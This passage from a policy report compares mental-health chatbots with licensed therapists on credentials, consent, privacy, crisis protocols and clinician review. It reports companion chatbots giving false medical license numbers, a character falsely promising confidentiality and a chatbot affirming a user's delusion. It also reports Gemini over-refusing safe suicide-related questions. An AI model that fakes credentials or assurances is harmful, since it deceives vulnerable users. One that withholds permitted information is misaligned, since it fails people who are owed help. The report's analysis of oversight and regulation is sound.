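Other services had the same problem as Character.AI. A month after the lawsuit, Spotlight PA used the state's method to test ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, which it chose using articles and online message boards (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). A reporter picked a ready-made doctor character, or wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when the reporter asked for one.

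The responses differed in ways that matter for the law. Talkie already offered a character named "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 1,300 followers and required no setup by the user. The character suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as "12345".

Replika's chatbot first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a false number only after the reporter told the chatbot that it was a doctor. A user who did the same would know where the idea came from, so the deception is milder, although someone confused or very young could still be misled. A law that treated the two cases the same would probably be too harsh on Replika or too lenient on Talkie.

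Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. This suggests that developers can prevent the false claim, though these assistants might still make it if a user were more persistent.

The test also can't show how often ordinary users see false claims. Spotlight PA chose popular services instead of a random sample, and the reporter steered each conversation toward a license number. The test covered only claims to be a doctor, so a chatbot that refused to make one might still have claimed to be a licensed counselor. But a regulator can act on a particular chatbot without knowing how common false claims are, because one conversation with "Dr. Jenna" is enough to show what that character told that user.

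### Why bans on false titles work for software

Bans on false professional titles apply to chatbots almost unchanged. To enforce them, an investigator saves the conversation and asks the licensing board whether the license the chatbot claimed exists. Neither step requires clinical judgment, and the board can check the claim exactly as it would for a person.

Judging the care is much harder than checking a credential. In a study Kraschnewski co-wrote, physicians judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time. To decide whether that is good enough, a regulator would have to know which cases the models got wrong, how badly, and what the patients would have done otherwise. The license number in "Emilie's" reply was false regardless of how accurate the model's diagnoses were.

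These bans can also be easy to obey. A company can train its model to answer no when a user sincerely asks whether it has a license, and can search its service for characters that advertise one. People could still write stories about psychiatrists. Nevada, Tennessee and California have written bans of this kind specifically for AI. Pennsylvania's suit will test whether states needed new laws. The older laws have gaps between professions, because the Board of Medicine enforces the rules for doctors, and a different board would probably handle a character that claimed to be a licensed social worker.

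A ban on false titles does not cover other false assurances. In tests by two consumer groups, a Character.AI "therapist" told the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes this promise from the attorneys general's notice to the bankruptcy court, where the company was offering users' conversations for sale. The character could have made the same promise without mentioning a license. Investigators can also use documents to prove that such a promise is false, but they need a law that covers it, such as Colorado's rule on claims of confidentiality.

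The larger limit is that credential checks don't catch a chatbot that admits it has no license. If "Emilie" had called itself an unlicensed AI and given the same advice about medication, the board could not have relied on a false title or license number. It would have had to argue that the conversation itself was the practice of medicine, which is a much more contested question.

### Why verification does not

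Primary-source verification works for therapists because the body that issued the credential keeps a record of it. If a chatbot claims a license, a user can ask the licensing board and learn that the claim is false. If the chatbot makes no such claim, there is usually no independent body that can verify its maker's description of it. Users can read that description on the maker's website, but relying on it is like accepting a therapist's own photocopy of a license. Software cleared by the Food and Drug Administration is an exception, because the agency can confirm the clearance.

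A license number can also mislead. A chatbot that makes up numbers could by chance produce one that belongs to a real doctor. A user who looked it up would find a valid license, as Randolph's clients would have. The doctor's name might not match the one the chatbot gave, but if the user mentions the doctor's name, the chatbot can start using it.

Companies file safety policies to qualify for Utah's affirmative defense. These filings are the beginnings of a record that users and regulators could consult, but they would need considerably more detail to serve as a public register.

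| Entry | What the register would record | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Legal name, address, current owner and a contact for legal papers | Finding someone to pursue, including after a sale |
| Product names | Every name under which the company offers the same software | Connecting complaints about one system sold under several brands |
| Version | The underlying model, the company's main instructions to it and the date of each change | Knowing which software a complaint is about |
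| Permitted uses | What the software may do, for which users and in which states | Spotting a journaling app that has started treating depression |
| Testing | Who tested it, which version they tested and where to read the results | Checking claims such as "clinically tested" |
| History | Orders, confirmed complaints and withdrawals from sale | Recognizing a banned product that returns under a new name |

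The version entry would be the hardest to get right. If every change required a new entry, a company that adjusted its software weekly would file 52 a year and nobody would read them. But companies allowed to decide for themselves which changes were important could leave out the ones that mattered. A workable rule might require a new entry when the company replaces the underlying model or changes how the chatbot responds to talk of suicide, diagnosis or medication.

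A company could also register a careful version of its chatbot and run a cheaper one, just as Brightside's records named one woman while clients talked to another. Users couldn't see the difference, but regulators could look for it by saving test conversations at registration and repeating them on the public app without warning, much as Pennsylvania's investigator did with "Emilie". The answers would vary somewhat from day to day, so the comparison would catch large changes more reliably than small ones.

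Services like Character.AI would need separate treatment, because a register listing 18 million characters would be useless. The state could register the service as a whole, with entertainment as its permitted use. A character that offered to assess someone for medication would then be outside that use, and the company would be held responsible.

Registration would probably have to be compulsory for any product marketed for mental health, because the makers of the worst products would not join a voluntary register, just as Utah expected the worst life coaches not to. States would still be unable to enforce the requirement against some companies. Any app on the register could also advertise itself as "state-registered", so each entry, and any advertisement that mentions it, should state plainly whether the state has tested the software or only recorded its name.

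## Consent, privacy and crisis response

A public register could help users find out who makes a chatbot, but they would still need to know what they are agreeing to, who else may read the conversation, and what will happen if they mention suicide. Remote therapists have duties on all three, and since 2025 states have written chatbot rules that cover some of the same issues.

### What a telehealth client agrees to

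Therapists need a client's informed consent before any treatment, and many states add requirements for remote care. In California, for example, a regulation requires counselors, clinical social workers and marriage and family therapists who are about to treat a client remotely to obtain consent, explain the risks and limits of telehealth and give the client their license number. They must also document a reasonable effort to find emergency services near the client. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics covers practical matters, such as what to do if the connection fails and how soon the counselor will answer messages.

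Consent involves a conversation as well as a form. A therapist can notice that a client is confused, and a client can agree to video sessions but refuse recording.

Chatbot laws require much less. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve states with laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users they are talking to AI. New York requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. For adults, California requires it only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. A companion chatbot with a cartoon robot face might therefore need to give adults the notice in New York but not in California.

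A user who reads the notice learns only that the character is software, and may still not know whether the company's staff can read the conversation or whether anyone will call for help in an emergency. Neither state's notice rule requires the user to agree to anything.

A company could provide most of the information in telehealth consent without employing a clinician. Checking that the user understood it is harder, but software can do some of that. For instance, before the first conversation, the app could ask, "If you say you are in danger, will anyone come?" and explain the answer to users who get it wrong. Users' answers would be better evidence of understanding than a click on "I agree".

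### Whether AI notices change behavior

Experiments in other settings show that people react when they learn they are dealing with a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

People may also reveal more to a machine. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer, telling some that it was automated and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed sadness more openly. Telling users that they are talking to an AI could therefore encourage them to confide in a service that offers weaker confidentiality than a therapist.

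In a third experiment, on emotional support, Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that labeling a reply as AI reduced the effect. Depending on the user, that reduction could be a drawback of the disclosure notice or its intended purpose.

None of these experiments tested a reminder that appears three hours into a conversation with a companion chatbot the user has talked to for months. That user already knows it is software, so if the reminder works, it probably does so by interrupting the conversation. Companies could test this by varying the timing and wording, then comparing how long people stay and whether they contact anyone else afterward. The opening notice is easier to defend without such data because it imposes almost no burden and some users do mistake the chatbot for a person.

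### Confidentiality, privilege and HIPAA

Under the duty of confidentiality, a therapist may not disclose what a client says unless the client agrees or the law makes an exception. Privilege is narrower and lets the client keep these conversations out of evidence in court.

The Supreme Court recognized this privilege for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. A police officer had shot and killed a man, then had about 50 sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the social worker's notes. The Court refused, reasoning that therapy depends on trust and that people would say less if their words could later become evidence. It protected communications with licensed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers.

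No such privilege covers a conversation with only a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that a court could make the company produce a user's conversations with ChatGPT. These records can also contain much more than a therapist's notes. In a custody dispute, the notes might record that a parent felt hopeless in March, while a chatbot's log would have every word the parent typed.

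A legislature could create a privilege for chatbot conversations, and the reasoning in *Jaffee* would partly support it, since chatbot users, like therapy patients, say less if they fear exposure. But the *Jaffee* privilege applies to conversations with a licensed professional in the course of treatment, while people use the same chatbot for their divorce, their taxes and their children's homework. A law for chatbots would need some other way to decide which conversations are privileged.

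The federal health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), leaves another gap. It applies to health insurers, most providers who bill electronically, and companies that handle data for them. It generally covers a hospital's chatbot for its patients but not an app that someone downloads at home, even if the person types the same sentences into both. Some therapists who take only cash are also outside HIPAA, but state law still requires them to keep clients' information confidential, and they can lose their licenses if they don't.

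### What BetterHelp and Cerebral gave to advertisers

BetterHelp's intake questionnaire asked about depression, medication and suicidal thoughts. The company told new customers that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". In March 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that BetterHelp had used customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire answers for advertising and disclosed them to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo.

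The disclosures affected more than 7 million people, according to Lesley Fair, writing for the agency. In 2017 BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of all its current and former clients, nearly 2 million, to Facebook so that Facebook could show them ads about referring their friends. At another time it told Facebook which of its visitors and users, 1.5 million people in all, had been in therapy before. It also gave Snapchat the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million former visitors.

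BetterHelp put no limits on what these companies could do with the data, so Facebook could use it for its own research and product development. BetterHelp's website also displayed a HIPAA seal among seals from outside organizations. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, no government agency or other third party had reviewed the company's practices for HIPAA compliance.

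BetterHelp responded that it had used "limited, encrypted information" and that the practice was standard in the industry. The encryption can't have hidden much from Facebook, which had to match the email addresses to its own users to show them ads. The claim that the practice was standard is more plausible, and more worrying for customers of other companies.

The FTC finalized its order against BetterHelp in July 2023. The company had to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, stop sharing health data for advertising, and ask recipients to delete the data they had already received. It must get a person's express consent before sharing their data for most other purposes. An independent assessor must review its privacy program every two years for 20 years.

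The FTC announced that about 800,000 people were eligible for refunds, an average of less than $10 each from a service that cost at least $60 a week. It reported sending nearly $5.2 million in June 2024 and more than $2.6 million in a second round to people who had accepted the first payment. The continuing restrictions probably matter more to BetterHelp than the refunds, especially since each violation of a final order could cost up to $50,120 in 2023.

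Cerebral, an online mental health company, disclosed data through tracking tools, which are pieces of code on a website or app that send information about visitors to other companies. In April 2024, the FTC alleged that these tools had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The information included names, addresses, prescription histories and insurance details.

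Cerebral also failed to protect patient information in ways unrelated to advertising technology. It mailed over 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, whose wording appeared to reveal their diagnoses. From May to December 2021, it failed to block former employees from patients' medical records. Its log-in system sometimes showed patients one another's files when they signed in at the same time.

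The proposed order, which needed a federal court's approval, would permanently ban Cerebral from using or disclosing health information for most advertising. The company would also have to post a notice about the allegations on its website and delete most data it didn't need for treatment, payment or health care operations, unless customers agreed to let it keep the data. It would pay nearly $5.1 million in refunds for making subscriptions hard to cancel, not for the privacy violations. The order would also impose a $10 million civil penalty but suspend $8 million of it because Cerebral couldn't pay the full amount. The government continued its case against the former chief executive, Kyle Robertson (HIT Consultant, 2024).

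### Why consumer-protection law reached these companies

BetterHelp, rather than any of its therapists, uploaded its customer list to Facebook, and licensing boards have little authority over companies. A board could have investigated therapists who knew about the practice, but punishing them would not have changed the company's advertising.

Most of the people affected were not clients. According to Fair, more than 2 million people had signed up since BetterHelp began, while the company shared the information of more than 7 million. Many had only visited the site or filled in the questionnaire, so they had no therapist with a duty to keep their information confidential.

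The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, whoever commits them, so the FTC didn't have to show that BetterHelp was practicing therapy or that HIPAA applied. It could compare the company's promises with its conduct, much as Pennsylvania's investigator compared a chatbot's license number with the state's format.

This approach applies to chatbots with little change. The Character.AI "therapist" that assured testers of privacy made almost the same promise as BetterHelp. A company that makes no promises can still break the law. Two of the eight counts against BetterHelp alleged unfairness, for failing to protect health data and using it without express consent, and neither depended on a false statement.

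Enforcement after the fact is slow, however. BetterHelp uploaded its clients' addresses in 2017, and the order became final six years later. The order also binds only BetterHelp, while a statute such as Utah's limits on data and advertising applies to every covered company from its first day. Deleting data, refusing to sell it and honoring a promise of privacy require managers and engineers, but not clinicians.

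### What a remote therapist does in a crisis

For a therapist, preparation for a crisis starts before anyone is in danger. The usual steps are:

1. **Confirm the location.** The therapist asks at the start of each session where the client is.
2. **Get an emergency contact.** The client names someone nearby whom the therapist may call.
3. **Assess the risk.** If the client mentions suicide, the therapist asks directly about intent, plans, past attempts and access to anything dangerous.
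4. **Agree on a plan.** If the danger is not immediate, the two decide how the client will stay safe, whom the client will call and when they will talk again.
5. **Send help.** If the danger is immediate, the therapist stays on the call if possible and contacts the client's local emergency services.

The last step is harder at a distance. Suppose the client from New Jersey is suicidal in a New York hotel room and the counselor dials 911 from Philadelphia. The call will reach dispatchers in Philadelphia, who must transfer it. A counselor who has already looked up the direct number for New York's emergency services can save time.

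Platforms can collect some of this information for their therapists. BetterHelp asked customers for a phone number and an emergency contact. A chatbot company could do the same, although a user who chose a chatbot to avoid involving other people might stop using it.

The duty to warn, which concerns danger to someone other than the patient, comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

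Many states now require therapists to act on a serious threat, while Texas permits but doesn't require them to tell the police or medical staff. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal declined to extend *Tarasoff* to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents. Therapists must still treat suicidal clients competently, which may include breaking confidentiality, but they have to judge when to do so.

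### New York's and California's companion laws

New York enacted the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects one, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

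Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that does only two of these. It also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for research, technical assistance or making work more efficient, so companies that sell general-purpose assistants have a good argument that the law doesn't cover them.

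California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is broader. As enacted, it covers AI that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). A general-purpose assistant might qualify. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, has since amended SB 243 to add protections for children. New York's penalties and notice rules come from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), and those for Adam's Law from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

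| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | All users | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Users under 18 |
| AI notice | At the start, then every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a break reminder every three hours | Repeated during long interactions, in language suited to children |
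| What triggers a crisis response | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Same | Same, with a further duty if the threat is credible and imminent |
| Required response | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, then a notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
| Reporting | None | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Risk assessments and independent audits |
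| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Private lawsuits, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher | Public prosecutors, and lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm |

Adam's Law comes closest to what a therapist does because it distinguishes between levels of danger. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets a company instead give the child a quick way to connect to 988. It also forbids notifying a parent if that could put the child at risk of serious harm.

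If the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of these conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, if practicable, notify a parent. The records could help a family find out what happened, but keeping them leaves a child's private conversations on the company's servers.

The amendments could leave children with fewer protections under state law in the first half of 2027 than they have now. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminders, but its own version of those protections doesn't start until July 1, 2027. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so unless another provision delays the deletion, it could take effect six months before the new protections start.

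SB 243's yearly reports will be hard to interpret. If a company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, it may have more suicidal users, a better detector, or a detector that wrongly flags more messages, such as quoted song lyrics. The count also leaves out suicidal users the detector missed. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but clinicians would have to review a sample of conversations, including ones with no referral, to estimate how often the detector fails.

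### Ten more states in 2026

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted eleven states with chatbot laws in June 2026 and expected Hawaii to become the twelfth. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve by September 1. Ten states had joined New York and California that year: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's law was already in force, and the other nine states' laws take effect in 2027. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts eleven states but includes only laws that the author could read in an official source.

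All twelve states require a crisis protocol. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further response for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law is the most specific, because companies must use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot should do when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number. Several laws extend the protocols to eating disorders or violence toward others. But referring a user to a hotline does not warn an intended victim, so these provisions are not equivalent to the duty in *Tarasoff*.

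New York passed a second law in October. Starting January 1, it bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, such as encouraging secrecy or suggesting that the chatbot has feelings, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). More laws are likely, since legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

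### How chatbots have responded in tests

In a 2025 paper in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinical experts had rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest risk category, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer directly, so it withheld more information that the experts considered safe.

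Smaller products did worse. *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, a 2025 study by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues, tested 29 chatbots with a series of messages that suggested increasing suicide risk. The researchers rated none of the chatbots' responses as adequate, 15 as marginal and 14 as inadequate, often because the chatbot failed to provide emergency contact information. By that measure, many of these products would have struggled with the one task that New York's law requires.

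Developers can improve these results. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI defined the desired behavior itself and chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of how often the model fails suicidal users. All these tests predate the models people use now, so they are better evidence that performance varies between products than of how good any current product is.

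Short tests can also miss failures that appear only after hours of conversation. California's legislature evidently worried about this, since Adam's Law mentions the risk that a company's safety measures will degrade and lists limits on long conversations as one possible control.

### Why a referral is easier to automate than a rescue

False alarms explain much of the difference. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million people each week and wrongly flag about 8 million, so roughly seven in eight alerts would be mistakes.

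False alarms are tolerable if an alert only displays a hotline number, because a novelist writing a sad scene can ignore it. Sending police to 8 million homes a week would be absurd, and some visits would be dangerous. A therapist faces the same uncertainty with only a few dozen clients, and can ask each one more questions before deciding what to do.

A chatbot can ask more questions too, and better models may eventually assess risk as well as clinicians do. But someone still has to weigh the danger against the harm of an unwanted visit, decide whether to override the person's wishes, and answer for that decision. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it had a small team of trained people review signs of acute distress before alerting parents.

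Locating users would remain a problem even with perfect judgment. New York's law and SB 243 don't require companies to know where users are, and an estimate from an IP address may not identify the right state, let alone the address. A company could ask for an address when someone first mentions suicide, but the person may be least willing to give it then. Asking every user in advance would work better in an emergency, but it would intrude on privacy as much as other location checks do.

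Under Adam's Law, a company can choose to offer a child a button that connects them to 988. The child still has to press the button, and the 988 counselor may have to start by asking where the child is.

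## What a licensed professional adds

A remote therapist who sends police to a client's home has held the conversation, judged the danger and taken responsibility for the decision. Laws that call for a "licensed professional" often treat these as a single job, but they can be separated. A professional can conduct therapy, review the work of another person or a program, or answer for the result if it harms a client. States already let people without a full license conduct therapy, as long as a licensed person reviews their work and answers for it.

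### Conducting, reviewing and answering

Illinois requires a licensed professional to conduct the therapy, so a company can't comply by hiring therapists to read transcripts afterward. The same act requires a licensed professional to review treatment plans drafted by AI, and Vermont requires similar review for the AI tools that therapists use with clients.

Utah's affirmative defense depends on a company that can take responsibility for its chatbot. Licensed therapists must help develop the software, but no therapist has to conduct or review any particular conversation. Rhode Island divides responsibility between the therapist who recommends a chatbot and the vendor that designed it.

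These divisions can leave a clinician answerable for software that they can't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A California bill, AB 2575, would have addressed part of this problem by protecting clinicians who override decision-support software and limiting the use of a clinician's failure to override it as a defense against liability. Governor Newsom vetoed it on the same day as the bill on AI therapy. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards, but he did not discuss the liability provision in his message.

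The difference matters to a therapist whose employer has bought an AI tool and expects everyone to use it. The employer may argue that a professional should have caught the tool's bad advice, but may also complain that the therapist is slow if they keep rejecting its advice. A rule that requires human review works only if reviewers have time to disagree with the tool and won't lose their jobs for doing so.

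### How trainees practice under someone else's license

Trainees see clients before they qualify for a full license. In Texas, associate counselors must complete 3,000 supervised hours over at least 18 months, including 1,500 hours of direct counseling, according to the Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *Supervision FAQs*. They must receive at least four hours of supervision a month. At that minimum, an associate who finishes in 18 months would get 72 hours of supervision, or about one for every 21 hours with clients. Under Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, associates must remain supervised until they receive the full license, even if they have completed the 3,000 hours.

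California requires more supervision for beginners. CAMFT's *Supervision Basics* explains that trainees, who are still students, need one unit of supervision for every five hours of therapy. A unit is one hour alone or with one other supervisee, or two hours in a group. Associates, who have graduated, need one unit for their first ten hours of counseling in a week. In 2016, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences said that an associate with more than ten client hours needed one more hour of supervision. Under that rule, an associate who sees clients for 25 hours a week would get two hours of supervision.

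CAMFT's *Supervised Experience* also lists requirements for supervisors: two years with a license before supervising anyone, a license in good standing, and at least two years of recent work as a therapist or supervisor. An older version of the state's social work law, in Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 4996.23*, defined supervision as "responsibility for, and control of" the quality of the services, and excluded consultation and discussion with peers. It also required the supervisor to sign a statement of responsibility under penalty of perjury.

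A supervisor can tell a trainee to change how they respond to a client, or to stop seeing that client. A consultant to a chatbot company may lack that control. A therapist who reads a few transcripts each week and sends comments to the engineers is more like a peer in a discussion group, unless the company has to act on the comments.

Texas also lets associates pay supervisors for their time but forbids associates to employ them, so trainees are not assessed by their own employees. A chatbot company that hires its own reviewers has the arrangement that Texas forbids, and the reviewers may find it hard to report a problem that would delay a release.

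Software is easier to supervise than a trainee in one respect, because a chatbot company can keep every word of a session. A trainee's supervisor learns much of what happened from the trainee, who may forget the worst moment or leave it out from embarrassment. Complete records also create privacy risks.

### Peer supporters and crisis volunteers

Federal guidance from 2007 lets states pay for peer support through Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, if the supporters are trained and certified and a competent mental health professional supervises them. States don't require supporters to have a graduate degree, partly because that isn't what clients are looking for.

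Crisis lines let volunteers talk to suicidal people after fairly short training. Crisis Text Line, for instance, trains its volunteers for about 30 hours, and paid supervisors can follow conversations live and step in.

Volunteers compared well with paid staff in two studies of crisis lines. Brian Mishara and colleagues (2016) had researchers listen silently to 1,431 calls to US crisis lines, some staffed by volunteers and others by paid professionals. The volunteer centers assessed risk more often, showed more empathy and had better outcomes by the end of the call. In the second study, in Quebec, outcomes did not differ significantly between volunteers and paid staff, but helpers with more than 140 hours of experience on calls did better than those with less.

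The American centers differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that professionals make worse crisis workers. Many helpers also missed basic steps. In an earlier analysis of the same calls, Mishara and colleagues (2007) found that about half the callers were never asked whether they were thinking of suicide. A crisis call is also meant only to get someone safely through the next few hours, while treating a person's depression for a year requires judgments that a crisis volunteer never has to make.

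Still, these arrangements weaken the claim that only a license holder can have a useful conversation about suicide or despair. They better support a requirement that a qualified person be able to see the work and stop it.

### What it costs to review a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week and a clinician needs 20 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 33,333 hours a week, or about 830 clinicians each spending 40 hours a week on review. If software flags 1% of the conversations and clinicians review only those, for five minutes each, the work takes 83 hours a week, or about two clinicians.

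The supervision rules for trainees fall between these extremes. The table assumes that each conversation also lasts 20 minutes, all supervision is individual, and a clinician costs $100,000 a year.

| What clinicians do | Hours per week | Full-time clinicians | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every conversation for 20 minutes | 33,333 | 833 | $16.00 |
| Supervise at California's ratio for trainees, 1 hour to 5 | 6,667 | 167 | $3.20 |
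| Supervise at the Texas minimum for associates, about 1 hour to 21 | 1,600 | 40 | $0.77 |
| Review a flagged 1% for 5 minutes each | 83 | 2 | $0.04 |

At $16 a conversation, the chatbot would still cost less than most therapy, but it could no longer be free or funded by a small subscription. It would also need hundreds of therapists in places already short of them. At four cents a conversation, review is cheap enough that a company would have no good reason to refuse it.

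Applying the trainee supervision ratios to chatbots would probably waste clinicians' time. Trainees can have quite different faults, so each needs a supervisor who knows them. Conversations with one version of a chatbot come from the same model and instructions, so a fault in one is likely to appear in others. A reviewer could learn a lot about 100,000 conversations by reading a few thousand chosen at random, at least until the company changes the model.

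### What a reviewer misses when software chooses the flags

Clinicians who review only flagged conversations depend on the flagging software. Suppose 500 of the week's 100,000 conversations contain something a clinician should act on, and the software flags 400 of them among its 1,000 alerts. The clinicians see those 400 but miss the other 100, which are among the 99,000 conversations that nobody opens.

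The conversations the software misses may also differ in kind from the ones it catches. A direct statement about suicide is fairly easy to detect, but a chatbot that has spent three weeks agreeing with a user's belief that the neighbors are poisoning them is much harder to detect, because each message may look supportive by itself. Even if the software did flag the conversation, a reviewer with five minutes might not see the problem.

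Experiments with other kinds of software show that people also watch less carefully when software is supposed to alert them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students using an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with no aid noticed 97% of the same events.

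Medical training reduces this problem but does not remove it. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, a task similar to flagging conversations. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it were less likely to find that cancer than readers who worked alone. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions for classifying mammograms, some deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

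None of these experiments used therapy conversations, and a clinician reading a transcript may be more skeptical than a radiologist working through a stack of images. But better software could make the problem worse, because reviewers get less practice at disagreeing with software when it is right more often.

The obvious remedy is for clinicians to also read conversations the software did not flag. If they read 1,000 at random each week, they would find about one of the 100 missed cases. After a year they would have found about 50, enough for a rough estimate of how often the software misses a case.

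But they would have to recognize those cases, and people are bad at noticing rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for particular objects. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A company could measure how often its reviewers miss bad conversations by secretly adding known examples to their queue, and should probably have to report how many they catch. Without that figure, a regulator learns very little from a company's statement that a licensed clinician reviews conversations.

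### How therapists answer for harm

A therapist who harms a client may face a board case and a lawsuit. The board case usually begins with a complaint:

1. **Screening.** Staff check whether the board has authority over the person and whether the alleged conduct would break its rules.
2. **Investigation.** An investigator collects the client's records, interviews people and may ask another therapist to assess the care.
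3. **Charges.** If the evidence is strong enough, the board files a formal accusation. Many therapists settle at this point.
4. **Hearing.** A therapist who contests the charges can present evidence and later appeal to a court.
5. **Discipline.** The board can issue a reprimand, impose probation with conditions such as supervision, or suspend or revoke the license. In an emergency, many boards can suspend a license before the hearing.

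Licensing boards discipline very few people. *Results from a National Study of Social Workers Sanctioned by State Licensing Boards* (Boland-Prom, 2009) covers 874 cases from 27 states between 1999 and 2004, or about five per state per year. Inappropriate relationships with clients outside therapy were among the most common reasons for sanctions. Boards also rarely discipline physicians, including psychiatrists. In a 2023 ranking by the consumer group Public Citizen, Michigan's medical board was the most active, with about 1.7 serious disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 physicians.

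Low numbers could mean that most therapists behave well or that boards miss most of the harm. Boards depend heavily on complaints, and clients may not complain because they are ashamed, want to forget the therapist, or don't know that what happened was wrong. Hundreds of Brightside patients talked to an impostor without exposing her.

Boards are also slow. ProPublica and the Los Angeles Times reported in 2009 that California's nursing board took more than three years on average to investigate and discipline nurses, some of whom kept working and harmed other patients. In 2010 the state began overhauling its health care boards, aiming to cut the average case from 36 months to between 12 and 18. Even at the faster rate, a therapist could see a weekly client more than 50 times before the board reached a decision.

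A malpractice suit serves a different purpose, because it can compensate the client. The client has to prove that the therapist owed them a duty of care, fell below the profession's standard and injured them as a result. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, since clients are usually unwell before therapy begins. A client can sue a trainee's supervisor as well as the trainee, which gives supervisors a financial reason to take the weekly supervision hours seriously.

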